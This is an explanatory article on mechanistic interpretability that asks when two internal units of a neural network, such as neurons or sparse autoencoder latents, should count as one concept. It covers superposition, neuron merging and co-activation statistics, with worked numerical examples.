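# When two internal features of a neural network should count as one concept

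## What does it mean for a network to have one concept or two?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of weights learned in training, then usually applies a simple function to the result, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The numbers in these lists are the network's activations. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces a new list at every layer for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

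Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network arrives at its output by studying its weights and activations. Much of this work consists of finding internal units, which are single quantities measurable on any input, and assigning a concept to each. For example, one unit is high when the text is in Arabic, and another is high when it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it.

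Catalogues of such units can have millions of entries for a large model, and many pairs of units are active on the same inputs, which researchers call co-activation. Two units that both respond to text about coffee might represent the same concept, or two concepts that often appear together. Merging them means treating them as one, either by replacing them with a single unit or by counting them as one in an explanation.

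### Neurons, directions and superposition

The most obvious unit is the neuron, a single position in a layer's list. Counting concepts would be easy if every neuron stood for one concept. Some do, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This difficulty motivated Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in an older vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

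A common explanation is that concepts lie along directions. A list of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space fixes the proportions in which the neurons contribute. When several concepts are present, their contributions add up. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example: if "dogs" is the vector [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Each concept has one direction, but both neurons contribute to both concepts, so neither neuron has a clear meaning of its own. How widely this holds is unsettled. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the view, that some concepts have directions, from a strong version, that all do, and they find good support only for the weak one.

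Directions also allow a network to hold more concepts than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for representing more features than there are dimensions.

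In a space of *n* dimensions, only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Using nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, since an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too, but a network can tolerate this if few features are active at once. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

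### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that match no single neuron, researchers need some way to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Each entry in that set is a latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the SAE as two equations. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into a list $f$ that records how strongly each latent fires:

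$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation:

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is usually the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the $b$ terms are fixed offsets, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds when it fires. In the standard version, training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

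$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The left-hand term measures how far the copy is from the original. The other term is the sparsity penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the total latent activity. Designers normally fix each decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the copy, by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents on each input.

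Suppose "dogs" now contributes (4, 0) and "jump" contributes (0, 3), so "dogs jump" gives $a$ = (4, 3). There are three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. The encoder's rows equal these directions, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is (0, 0, −5). The encoder then gives 4 for the "dogs" latent, 3 for the "jump" latent, and 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 − 5 = 0 for the third. The decoder returns 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (4, 3), which equals $a$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss is 0 for reconstruction plus 0.1 × 7 for sparsity, or 0.7.

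If we now change only the encoder's rows, to (1, −4/3), (−3/4, 1) and (5/4, 5/3), the "dogs" and "jump" latents are both zero on the same activation and the remaining latent is 5. Since 5 × (0.8, 0.6) is again (4, 3), the reconstruction is just as accurate, but the loss has fallen to 0.5. This SAE still uses separate latents when "dogs" or "jump" occurs alone, but it now uses a single latent for the combination. The loss has no term for concepts, and whether an SAE describes "dogs jump" with two latents or one depends in part on which description gives the lower loss.

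Anthropic used this kind of tool to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. An SAE supplies numbers and directions but doesn't name them. Researchers name a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or by having a language model read them, so a label such as "coffee" starts as a guess.

Three basic tools help to check such guesses. Ablation means removing a unit's contribution, for instance by setting a latent to zero, and running the rest of the network to see what changes. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to see what behaviour it promotes. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a chatbot that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its responses after Anthropic's researchers manipulated a direction for the bridge. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property that people have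 labelled, such as whether a text mentions dogs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, insist on distinguishing what probes show from what interventions such as ablation and steering show. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, while ablation and steering show that changing the activations changes the output, at least on the prompts that the researcher tried.

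### The unit and what it stands for

Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for things inside a network and for things in its input, which makes it unclear what they are counting when they count features. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples of this in a post titled *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* An influential 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues, for instance, describes features that "are connected by weights", which must be inside the network, but also neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are in the photograph. Williams proposed borrowing a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle, the internal thing that does the representing, and its content, which is what the vehicle represents. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles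 in connectionist systems*, had already urged researchers to be explicit about which entities in a neural network bear content, and had proposed a way to tell one vehicle from another.

Asking whether two features are one can therefore mean asking whether they are the same vehicle or whether they have the same content. Two maps of the same city are two vehicles with one content. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts looks like one vehicle with two contents. Someone who calls two latents "the same feature" may mean that the SAE contains a redundant part, or that both latents stand for coffee. Either claim can be true without the other.

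Even counting vehicles needs care, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent has two parts, a rule for when it fires and a direction it adds. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can add the same direction but never fire on the same input, or fire in perfect proportion to each other but add perpendicular directions. In both cases, the SAE can reconstruct its activations without error.

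A separate difficulty is explaining what gives a latent its content, such as what makes it stand for coffee rather than hot drinks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists several candidates, including the inputs that activate the vehicle, the outputs it helps produce, and its relations to other vehicles. Two researchers could agree on every measurement and still count different numbers of concepts if one determines content from the inputs and the other from the outputs.

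Published definitions of "feature" also divide between vehicle and content. Joshi and colleagues find the word used for several kinds of vehicle: neurons, directions, SAE latents and nodes in a circuit (a sub-network that carries out some task). Peng and colleagues also place the feature inside the network, as a number, and use "concept" for the quality of the input. Elhage and colleagues lean towards content and consider three definitions without committing to any. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", and that seems wrong to them. The second requires a feature to be a property that people can understand, which excludes any property a network has learned but people have not discovered. The third, which they prefer, defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron,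 though they admit that this is slightly circular.

Other definitions at least imply a rule for counting. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as units that cannot be disentangled into simpler factors, so anything that can be split further counts as more than one feature. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) treats a feature as a unit of data that is useful for later computation, which puts the focus on how the rest of the network uses it.

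*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical criterion for when a network's units are distinguishable. If at most *K* units are active at once, they stay distinguishable as long as the largest overlap between any two of their directions is below 1/(2*K* − 1), where overlap is a cosine-like quantity adjusted to the network's activations. With five active units, the limit is 1/9. The criterion distinguishes units as vehicles but doesn't determine whether they differ in content. When Hu and colleagues compared their units with HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into primitives chosen by experts, a few units each matched a primitive, but more commonly several units from different layers shared a single one.

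### Why two units fire together

Co-activation can come about in at least six ways, and the everyday versions are familiar.

1. The units may be duplicates, like two thermometers on the same wall. SAEs do produce near-copies of this kind, and Barez and colleagues blame weak sparsity pressure, unbalanced training data or training that has settled into a poor solution.

2. One unit may be general and the other specific. Every golden retriever is a dog and every dog is an animal, so a "golden retriever" unit should never fire without the "dog" unit, while "dog" often fires alone. *Feature Hedging* (2025) models the strict case with a general feature present on a quarter of inputs and a specific one present on a fifth of those and nowhere else. (In real SAEs the general latent sometimes fails to fire where the specific one does, which is known as feature absorption.)

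3. They may be pieces of one concept that has been split. A cook who divides a "baking" folder into bread, cakes and pastry will find that brioche belongs in more than one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports five separate latents for coffee in a single layer of one SAE. Larger SAEs tend to divide a smaller one's latents in this way, which is feature splitting.

4. They may be parts of a larger structure. Latitude and longitude fix a place jointly, and every place has both. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes groups of latents that work like this, active together across a whole continuous range of values. It also describes groups that work more like postcodes, where each latent covers its own patch and seldom fires alongside the others, so that parts of one structure need not fire together at all.

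5. One unit may help to cause the other, as a switch lights a lamp. In an image classifier, units for curves in an early layer may feed units for floppy ears further on.

6. The concepts may simply occur together in the data, like knives and forks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build such correlations into their artificial test data on purpose, because real features are rarely independent.

Nearly everyone would say that duplicate features represent one concept, and that features for "knife" and "fork" represent two. The cases in between are harder, and a pair can fit more than one category. For example, "espresso" and "coffee" are a specific and a general concept, but they might also be fragments of what a smaller SAE represented with one latent.

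### What a merge is for

There may be no correct answer to whether two units are one concept or two. Williams and colleagues deny that a network must have a single true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the real level, and on this view it is not necessarily a mistake when an SAE splits a latent. Joshi and colleagues draw a related contrast between an explanation that describes what is really in the network and one that merely serves its purpose. Elhage and colleagues, however, observe that the same features seem to form reliably across different models, and that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture. That would be odd if all decompositions were equally good. Still, some decompositions can be better than others without any one of them being best for every use.

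Different uses call for different standards for merging features. An engineer compressing an SAE needs the smaller version to return nearly the same numbers, but does not need to know what any latent means. Someone explaining why a model gave a particular answer can group two units if the difference between them played no part in that answer. In monitoring, where a unit's activity sets off an alarm, the errors that matter are missed cases and false alarms, so it can make sense to pool a general unit with a specific one even though their contents differ. Intervention requires a stricter standard, because ablating or steering a merged group changes everything its members do. A monitor for any talk of coffee could reasonably treat all five coffee latents as one, but a developer who wanted a model to stop recommending one brand of coffee and still explain how to brew it would have to know what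 each of the five does separately.

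## When can two units be merged with nothing lost?

The easiest units to merge are exact duplicates. If two neurons in the same layer have equal activations on every input, a researcher can delete one and add its outgoing weights to the other's without changing the network's output. A neuron's outgoing weights are the numbers by which the next layer multiplies its activation.

Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the two activations, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the weights that connect them to some neuron in the next layer. If $h_1 = h_2 = h$ on every input, the pair contributes

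$$\begin{aligned} a_1 h_1 + a_2 h_2 &= a_1 h + a_2 h \\ &= (a_1 + a_2)\,h \end{aligned}$$

which is what a single neuron with activation $h$ and outgoing weight $a_1 + a_2$ would contribute.

Suppose both neurons compute max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂), and the next layer has two neurons, A and B. The first duplicate has outgoing weights of 3 to A and 0.5 to B, and the second has −1 and 4. On the input (3, 1), both duplicates output 5, so A receives 3 × 5 − 1 × 5 = 10 and B receives 0.5 × 5 + 4 × 5 = 22.5. If we delete the second duplicate and change the first one's weights to 2 and 4.5, A still receives 10 and B 22.5. Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Data-free Parameter Pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, call this change to the weights the "surgery" step.

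### Reducible networks

In 1992 Héctor Sussmann worked out exactly when a simple kind of network has neurons to spare. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, sets out the result. The network has a single layer of $h$ neurons between its input and its output, and each neuron applies the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1:

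$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i)$$

Here $b_i$ is a neuron's incoming weight, $c_i$ is a fixed offset called its bias, and $a_i$ is its outgoing weight. The network is reducible if at least one of four conditions holds:

1. Some $a_i$ is zero. The neuron contributes nothing, so deleting it is harmless.
2. Some $b_i$ is zero. The neuron has the same activation on every input, and its constant contribution can go into $d$.
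3. Two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, $(b_i, c_i) = (b_j, c_j)$. They are duplicates, and neuron $j$ can do the work of both with the outgoing weight $a_j + a_i$.
4. Two neurons have opposite incoming weights and biases, $(b_i, c_i) = (-b_j, -c_j)$. Because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), each activation is the negative of the other, and neuron $j$ can do the work of both with the outgoing weight $a_j - a_i$.

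Sussmann proved that if none of these conditions holds, no network of this kind with fewer neurons computes the same function. Every function that these networks compute therefore requires a definite minimum number of neurons, which is a count of vehicles and not of concepts.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook because a search for units that are high together would never find such pairs. Suppose one neuron computes tanh(2*x* + 1) with an outgoing weight of 3, and another computes tanh(−2*x* − 1) with an outgoing weight of 1. One is high exactly when the other is low. If the first activation is *t*, together they contribute 3*t* − *t* = 2*t*, so the first neuron alone, with an outgoing weight of 2, can replace both. This works because tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). It fails for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every input where the neuron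 with the opposite weights and bias is active. ReLU networks have a different redundancy. If one neuron's activation is always twice another's, the larger one can be deleted, as long as the surgery step doubles its outgoing weight before adding it to the other's.

### Duplicates with different uses

The third condition places no restriction on the outgoing weights, so whether two units can be merged without loss depends on when they fire, not on how later layers use them. In the numerical example, one duplicate raised A and barely affected B, while the other lowered A and strongly raised B. They can still be merged because the next layer receives only the sum of their contributions. Outgoing weights to A of 100 and −98 would give the same result as 3 and −1, and Farrugia-Roberts shows that weight can be moved gradually from one duplicate to the other without ever changing the function. The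 network's outputs, even across all inputs, therefore don't determine how the effects are divided between the duplicates.

We can also reverse a merge by splitting a neuron into two copies and dividing its outgoing weights between them. If duplicates counted as two concepts, the number of concepts in a network could grow without limit while its outputs stayed the same.

All of this assumes that the network stays as it is. If someone ablates the first duplicate in the example, A receives −5 instead of 10, and if they ablate the second, A receives 15. With weights of 100 and −98, A would still receive 10 in the intact network, but the same ablations would give −490 and 500, so ablating redundant units one at a time can be misleading. Retraining also separates duplicates. Standard training adjusts a neuron's incoming weights according to how its activation affects the error, which depends on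 its outgoing weights. Duplicates with different outgoing weights will therefore usually receive different adjustments, and a single training step can be enough to make them respond to different inputs. A developer who merges them before retraining loses the chance for them to develop separately.

### Near-duplicates

Exact duplicates are very unlikely to arise by chance, since almost every setting of the weights is irreducible. In practice, the question is how much a merge loses when two neurons are merely similar. Srinivas and Babu derived a limit on the loss for a network with one hidden layer. Suppose that neurons $i$ and $j$ have lists of incoming weights $W_i$ and $W_j$. Deleting $j$ and giving its outgoing weight to $i$ changes the output by $a_j$ times the difference between their activations. For ReLU and other functions whose slope never exceeds 1, that difference is no larger than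 the difference between the weighted sums going into the two neurons, so

$$(\text{change in output})^2 \le a_j^2 \,\lVert W_i - W_j \rVert^2 \,\lVert X \rVert^2$$

where $X$ is the input. The last factor is the same for every pair, so they could rank pairs by $a_j^2 \lVert W_i - W_j \rVert^2$ without looking at any data. Their procedure merges the pair with the lowest score, updates the scores and repeats.

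The factor $a_j^2$ means that whether near-duplicates are close enough to merge depends on how their activations are used, as well as on how similar those activations are. If the second neuron in the earlier example computed max(0, 2*x*₁ − 0.9*x*₂), its activation on (3, 1) would be 5.1 instead of 5. A would then receive 9.9 before the merge and 10 after it, an error of 0.1. If the neuron's outgoing weight were −40 instead of −1, the same difference in activation would cause an error of 4.

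Srinivas and Babu tested the procedure on a handwritten-digit classifier that had 500 neurons in its largest layer and was 99.06% accurate. Removing 300 of those neurons lowered the accuracy to 98.98%, and removing 420 lowered it to 98.35%, compared with 91.37% when they removed 420 at random. Removing 470 lowered it to 94.18%. On a smaller network, the method failed completely without the surgery step, so the deleted neurons had been contributing to the output even though others could replace them.

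Similar weights are only one sign of redundancy. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) compares neurons' activations on a chosen set of inputs. It proves that if two neurons have equal activations on every input in the set, merging them leaves the network's output unchanged on that set. This allows more merges than comparing weights does, but the guarantee covers only the chosen inputs. If every picture in the set showed equal numbers of knives and forks, a neuron that counted knives and one that counted forks would have equal activations. The merged network could then give the wrong output for a picture of a knife alone.

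Ashok and colleagues wanted smaller networks because proving that no small change to an image can alter its label (verification) is very slow on large ones. They grouped neurons with similar activations, kept one from each group and calculated a limit on the resulting error. Each layer's limit combines the error from the previous layer with the distance between each neuron and its replacement, so small errors can build up.

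How much they could merge depended on the standard they set. When they allowed accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point, they could remove 39.9% of the neurons from a network with six layers of 300. They could remove far fewer when proofs about the smaller network had to transfer to the original. The verification tool had proved 197 of 200 images safe on an original network of this size. After they removed 13.3% of the neurons, 195 proofs still transferred, and the whole process took 36 minutes instead of 48. After they removed 19.4%, the tool still proved 196 images safe on the smaller network, but none of those proofs transferred because the error limits had become too loose.

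Engineers still use rules of this kind. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges neurons in the same layer if their activations are similar enough on a test batch and their activation patterns differ on few enough examples. *DOTResize* (2025) merges neurons to make large language models narrower.

### Redundancy in wide networks

Wider networks have more to merge. Ashok and colleagues could remove only 5.7% of a network with six layers of 50 neurons, but 61.7% of one with six layers of 1,000. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) offers a possible explanation. In several image classifiers, once the last hidden layer exceeded a certain width, its neurons tended to split into groups whose members carried identical information and differed only by independent noise. The number of groups grew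 in proportion to the width. These groups appeared only when the network fitted its training data perfectly and the training was regularised, meaning it included some pressure towards simpler solutions.

These groups are not duplicates in Sussmann's sense. The match is between whole groups, so a search for matching pairs of neurons could miss it. Merging the groups would also reduce accuracy. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) calls them clones and attributes the better accuracy of wider networks to averaging over them. The average of ten thermometers with independent errors is usually more accurate than a single reading, even though they all measure the same temperature. Similarly, several vehicles can share one content and each still be worth keeping.

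There is evidence of looser redundancy in language models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six neurons involved in the pattern of "an" followed by a vowel. With most other neurons in the same layers switched off, one neuron from layer 14 and one from layer 5 together reproduced the effect of all six almost exactly. Three other partners for the layer-14 neuron also worked fairly well. The paper calls this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions, and finds that the amount of redundancy varies between groups. Such neurons need not have equal activations, so the simple merge does not apply to them.

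### Shared directions in sparse autoencoders

The merging rule also applies to SAEs, with decoder directions in place of outgoing weights. If two latents always fire equally, one latent that adds the sum of their directions gives the same reconstruction. Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that training already discourages such pairs, because merging them lowers the sparsity penalty. That is true if the directions differ. When every direction has length 1, two latents that fire at 1 in perpendicular directions have a total activity of 2, while the merged latent has an activity of about 1.41. But if the directions are identical, the merged latent has to fire at 2, and the penalty doesn't change. The standard penalty therefore doesn't encourage merging the most obvious duplicates. Merging does help in an SAE that keeps only the *k* largest latents, because it frees one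 of the *k* places.

Zhang and Wang were more concerned with latents that share a direction but fire at different times. They propose that an SAE's latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units", the basic items used to explain the model. Ideally, latents and concepts would match one to one, at whatever level of detail the researcher has chosen. Each latent must then stand for one concept, every concept must have a latent, no latent can go unused, and no two latents can stand for the same concept (the non-redundancy criterion). They add that few latents should be active at once, so people can follow the explanation. If an SAE has more latents than there are concepts at the chosen level, some latents must either go unused or share a concept.

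Zhang and Wang measure redundancy by counting pairs of latents with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. They reason that a latent's concept lies in its decoder direction and not in its encoder. This is nearly the reverse of the test for neurons, which is based on when units fire and not on what they add. As a check, they had a language model describe what activates each latent, and compared the descriptions for 95,206 pairs. Pairs with more similar directions tended to have more similar descriptions, but the rank correlation was moderate, at 0.42.

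A cosine of 0.7 is also a loose standard for sameness. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much smaller than the angle between two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but still well above zero. If a single direction halfway between the two latents' directions replaced both, it would miss 15% of the squared length of a latent's contribution whenever that latent fired alone.

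Zhang and Wang applied their tests to more than 600 SAEs. They ranked latents by dominance, which is a latent's average share of the total activity on an input, and excluded pairs in which either latent never fired. Redundancy was uncommon overall. Even in the most dominant quarter, between 0.2% and 3.8% of latents had a redundant partner, depending on the type of SAE. But redundancy was concentrated among the dominant latents, which matter most for explanations. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active latent. Among the ten most dominant latents, between 21% and 40% had a redundant partner within the top quarter, depending on the type of SAE. Redundancy was worst in SAEs trained on very small models, and the largest model tested for redundancy had under 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the result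 extends to current systems.

Most of these redundant pairs would fail the test for neurons. Zhang and Wang checked where the latents in such pairs fired and found that only 29.9% of pairs were close to duplicates, with each latent active on at least 80% of the other's tokens. In 15.3% of pairs, one latent's tokens mostly fell within the other's, and in 21.5% the two fired on largely separate tokens. The remaining third partly overlapped.

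Zhang and Wang use the term feature sharding for latents that add nearly the same direction in separate contexts. In one SAE, for example, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but in the test text the first latent fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 tokens in common. Zhang and Wang then added each direction separately to the model's activations on prompts such as "The committee's primary", at points where neither latent was active. Both directions made "aim" more likely as the next word, by similar amounts. Someone studying what the two latents promote could reasonably count them as one, at least on these prompts. But replacing them with a single latent that fired in both contexts would lose the distinction between an article and a possessive.

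## How much does firing together show?

Exact duplicates are rare, and most pairs that look like candidates for merging fire together only part of the time. Researchers can measure this overlap in several ways, and different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair.

### Measuring the overlap

Suppose we run a language model on 10,000 tokens and record when two of its units fire. Unit A fires on 500 tokens. Unit B fires on 100, and A fires on all of those too. If the units were unrelated, we would expect them to fire together on about 500 × 100 / 10,000 = 5 tokens. They fire together on 100, which is 20 times as many.

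Let $n$ be the number of tokens, $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers on which each unit fires, and $n_{AB}$ the number on which both fire. Two conditional probabilities describe the overlap from each unit's side:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_B} \qquad P(B \mid A) = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A}$$

Jaccard similarity divides the shared tokens by the tokens on which at least one unit fires:

$$J = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A + n_B - n_{AB}}$$

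The phi coefficient compares the overlap with what chance would produce. It is 1 for units that always fire together, about 0 for unrelated units and negative for units that avoid each other. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, writes it as

$$\phi = \frac{n\,n_{AB} - n_A n_B}{\sqrt{n_A (n - n_A)\, n_B (n - n_B)}}$$

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) also starts from chance. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and expected overlap, which is 20 here, and rescales it to run from −1 to 1:

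$$\text{NPMI} = \frac{\ln\left(n\,n_{AB} / n_A n_B\right)}{-\ln\left(n_{AB}/n\right)}$$

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tried several such measures, including the simple matching coefficient, which is the share of tokens on which the units agree, whether both are active or both silent. For our pair, the results are:

| Measure | Value | What it suggests if taken alone |
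|---|---|---|
| P(A given B) | 1 | B is redundant, since A is always active already |
| P(B given A) | 0.2 | The units are mostly separate |
| Jaccard | 0.2 | The units are mostly separate |
| Simple matching | 0.96 | The units are nearly identical |
| Phi | 0.44 | The units are related but far from duplicates |
| NPMI | 0.65 | The units are strongly associated |

The simple matching coefficient is high only because both units are inactive on 9,500 tokens. Two units that each fired on 100 tokens, but never on the same token, would still score 0.98.

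A phi of 0.44 is very large compared with the average in an SAE that Levinson trained on GPT-2 Large, where the size of phi, ignoring its sign, averaged about 0.002 over some 209 million pairs of latents. Levinson values phi because it adjusts for how often each unit fires, but even with that adjustment, the highest possible phi differs from pair to pair. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ fixed at 500 and 100, phi rises with the number of shared tokens, which cannot exceed 100. So 0.44 is the highest phi this pair could have, and by the same reasoning its highest possible Jaccard similarity is 0.2.

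The two conditional probabilities differ greatly because A fires whenever B does but usually fires without B. We would expect this if A stood for a general concept and B for a specific one. *Broken Latents*, a study of co-occurring features in toy models, uses the example of "animal" and "dog". Jaccard, phi and NPMI stay the same if A and B swap places, so they can't show which unit is more general. Two units that each fired on 300 tokens and shared 100 would also have a Jaccard similarity of 0.2, even though each would fire on 200 tokens without the other.

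Containment is still only a pattern in the sample. If every mention of a saucer happened to be in a sentence about coffee, a saucer unit might fire only where a coffee unit did, even though a saucer is not a kind of coffee. Feature absorption can also remove containment where one concept really is a case of the other.

All these measures ignore how strongly the units fire. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation takes strength into account, and it can differ greatly from phi. Suppose B always fires at strength 1, while A fires at 10 on the 100 shared tokens and at 1 on its other 400. The correlation is then 0.98. If A instead fires at 1 on the shared tokens and at 10 on the other 400, the correlation falls to 0.03, even though both units fire on the same tokens as before.

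### Different concepts that fire together

The researcher also has to choose what counts as "together". A unit for knives and a unit for forks may never fire on the same token, but they will often fire in the same recipe. Li and colleagues counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired with a strength above 1 within the same block of 256 tokens. They counted co-occurrences among about 16,000 latents from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and used the counts to group the latents.

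When the latents were divided into two groups, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. Each group contained thousands of latents, so its members shared a kind of document rather than a single concept.

Li and colleagues also found that these groups matched groups based on decoder directions much better than chance, and that phi gave the closest match. Latents that fire together therefore tend to have similar decoder directions. If a pair passes both tests, the second result adds less evidence than it would if the tests were independent.

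Co-occurrence can even be used to find pairs of different concepts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used it to look for unexpected associations in collections of text. They recorded which latents fired anywhere in each document, then kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 whose written labels had a similarity below 0.2. The label condition was meant to remove obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

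To test the method, they hid ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the artificial texts were in Croatian and full of emojis, some explained the rules of baseball in slang, and some gave conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone. The method recovered all these associations. In a sample of 5,000 internet comments, latents for offensive language co-occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. They also examined 5,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models. There, latents for questions and answers co-occurred with latents for software because the Pile contains many pages from Stack Exchange, where programmers answer each other's questions.

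"Question" and "software" are clearly separate concepts despite this association. The invented pair A and B, with an NPMI of 0.65, would pass the same cut-off, so a high NPMI cannot distinguish an association like this from the relation between a general concept and one of its cases. Jiang and colleagues used the labels to make that distinction. Because labels can be wrong, they relabelled the latents in the pairs they found and had a language model check how often the concepts actually occurred together. These associations generally held up better than those suggested by a language model or by an older statistical method.

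Heavy co-occurrence can also prevent an SAE from learning separate latents. In experiments with artificial data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found clear signs that an SAE had learned the individual features only when the paper's measure of their co-occurrence was below 1/16. If an SAE has one latent where we expected two, the network may still have two concepts that rarely appeared apart in the training text.

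Some units fire alongside almost any other unit because they are almost always active. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports latents in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that are active on more than 90% of tokens. One of them has a label about climate change but fires on 96.67% of tokens. If A were this latent and had nothing to do with B, it would still fire on about 97 of B's 100 tokens, while B would fire on only 1% of A's. We would expect the same asymmetry from a general and a specific concept, but for this unrelated pair, phi and NPMI would both be close to zero. The asymmetry is only informative if the overlap is also well above chance.

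The choice of text or images can also create a perfect match. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, imagines a researcher looking for a network's representation of basketballs in a set of pictures where basketballs are the only orange objects. The direction the researcher finds might represent "orange" instead. If every basketball in the set is orange, a unit for basketballs and a unit for orange things will fire on the same pictures, and every measure in the table will equal 1 until the set includes a picture of another orange object, such as a tangerine.

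For some pairs of concepts, no such picture exists. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and vice versa, so units for the two properties would fire on the same triangles in any collection. If they also fired equally strongly, a researcher could merge them without changing the network's output. The units could still stand for two concepts, but only if a unit's content depends on more than which inputs activate it. On Freiesleben's definition, a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the network's predictions.

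### Separating structure from accident

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes two reasons for co-activation. Latents may fire together because they jointly represent one thing, which is structural co-activation, or because the things they represent tend to appear together in the data. Raw counts mix the two. To separate them, the paper borrows the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. In this model, the odds that latent $i$ is active depend on which of the other latents are active:

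$$\ln \frac{P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{others})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{others})} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j$$

The number $h_i$ reflects how readily latent $i$ fires in general, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ reflects how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ tend to fire together after accounting for all the others. A latent that fires on nearly everything gets a large $h$ and weak couplings. If "knife" and "fork" fire together only because both go with "restaurant", the model can fit this by coupling each of them to "restaurant" and not to each other. A negative coupling means two latents exclude each other.

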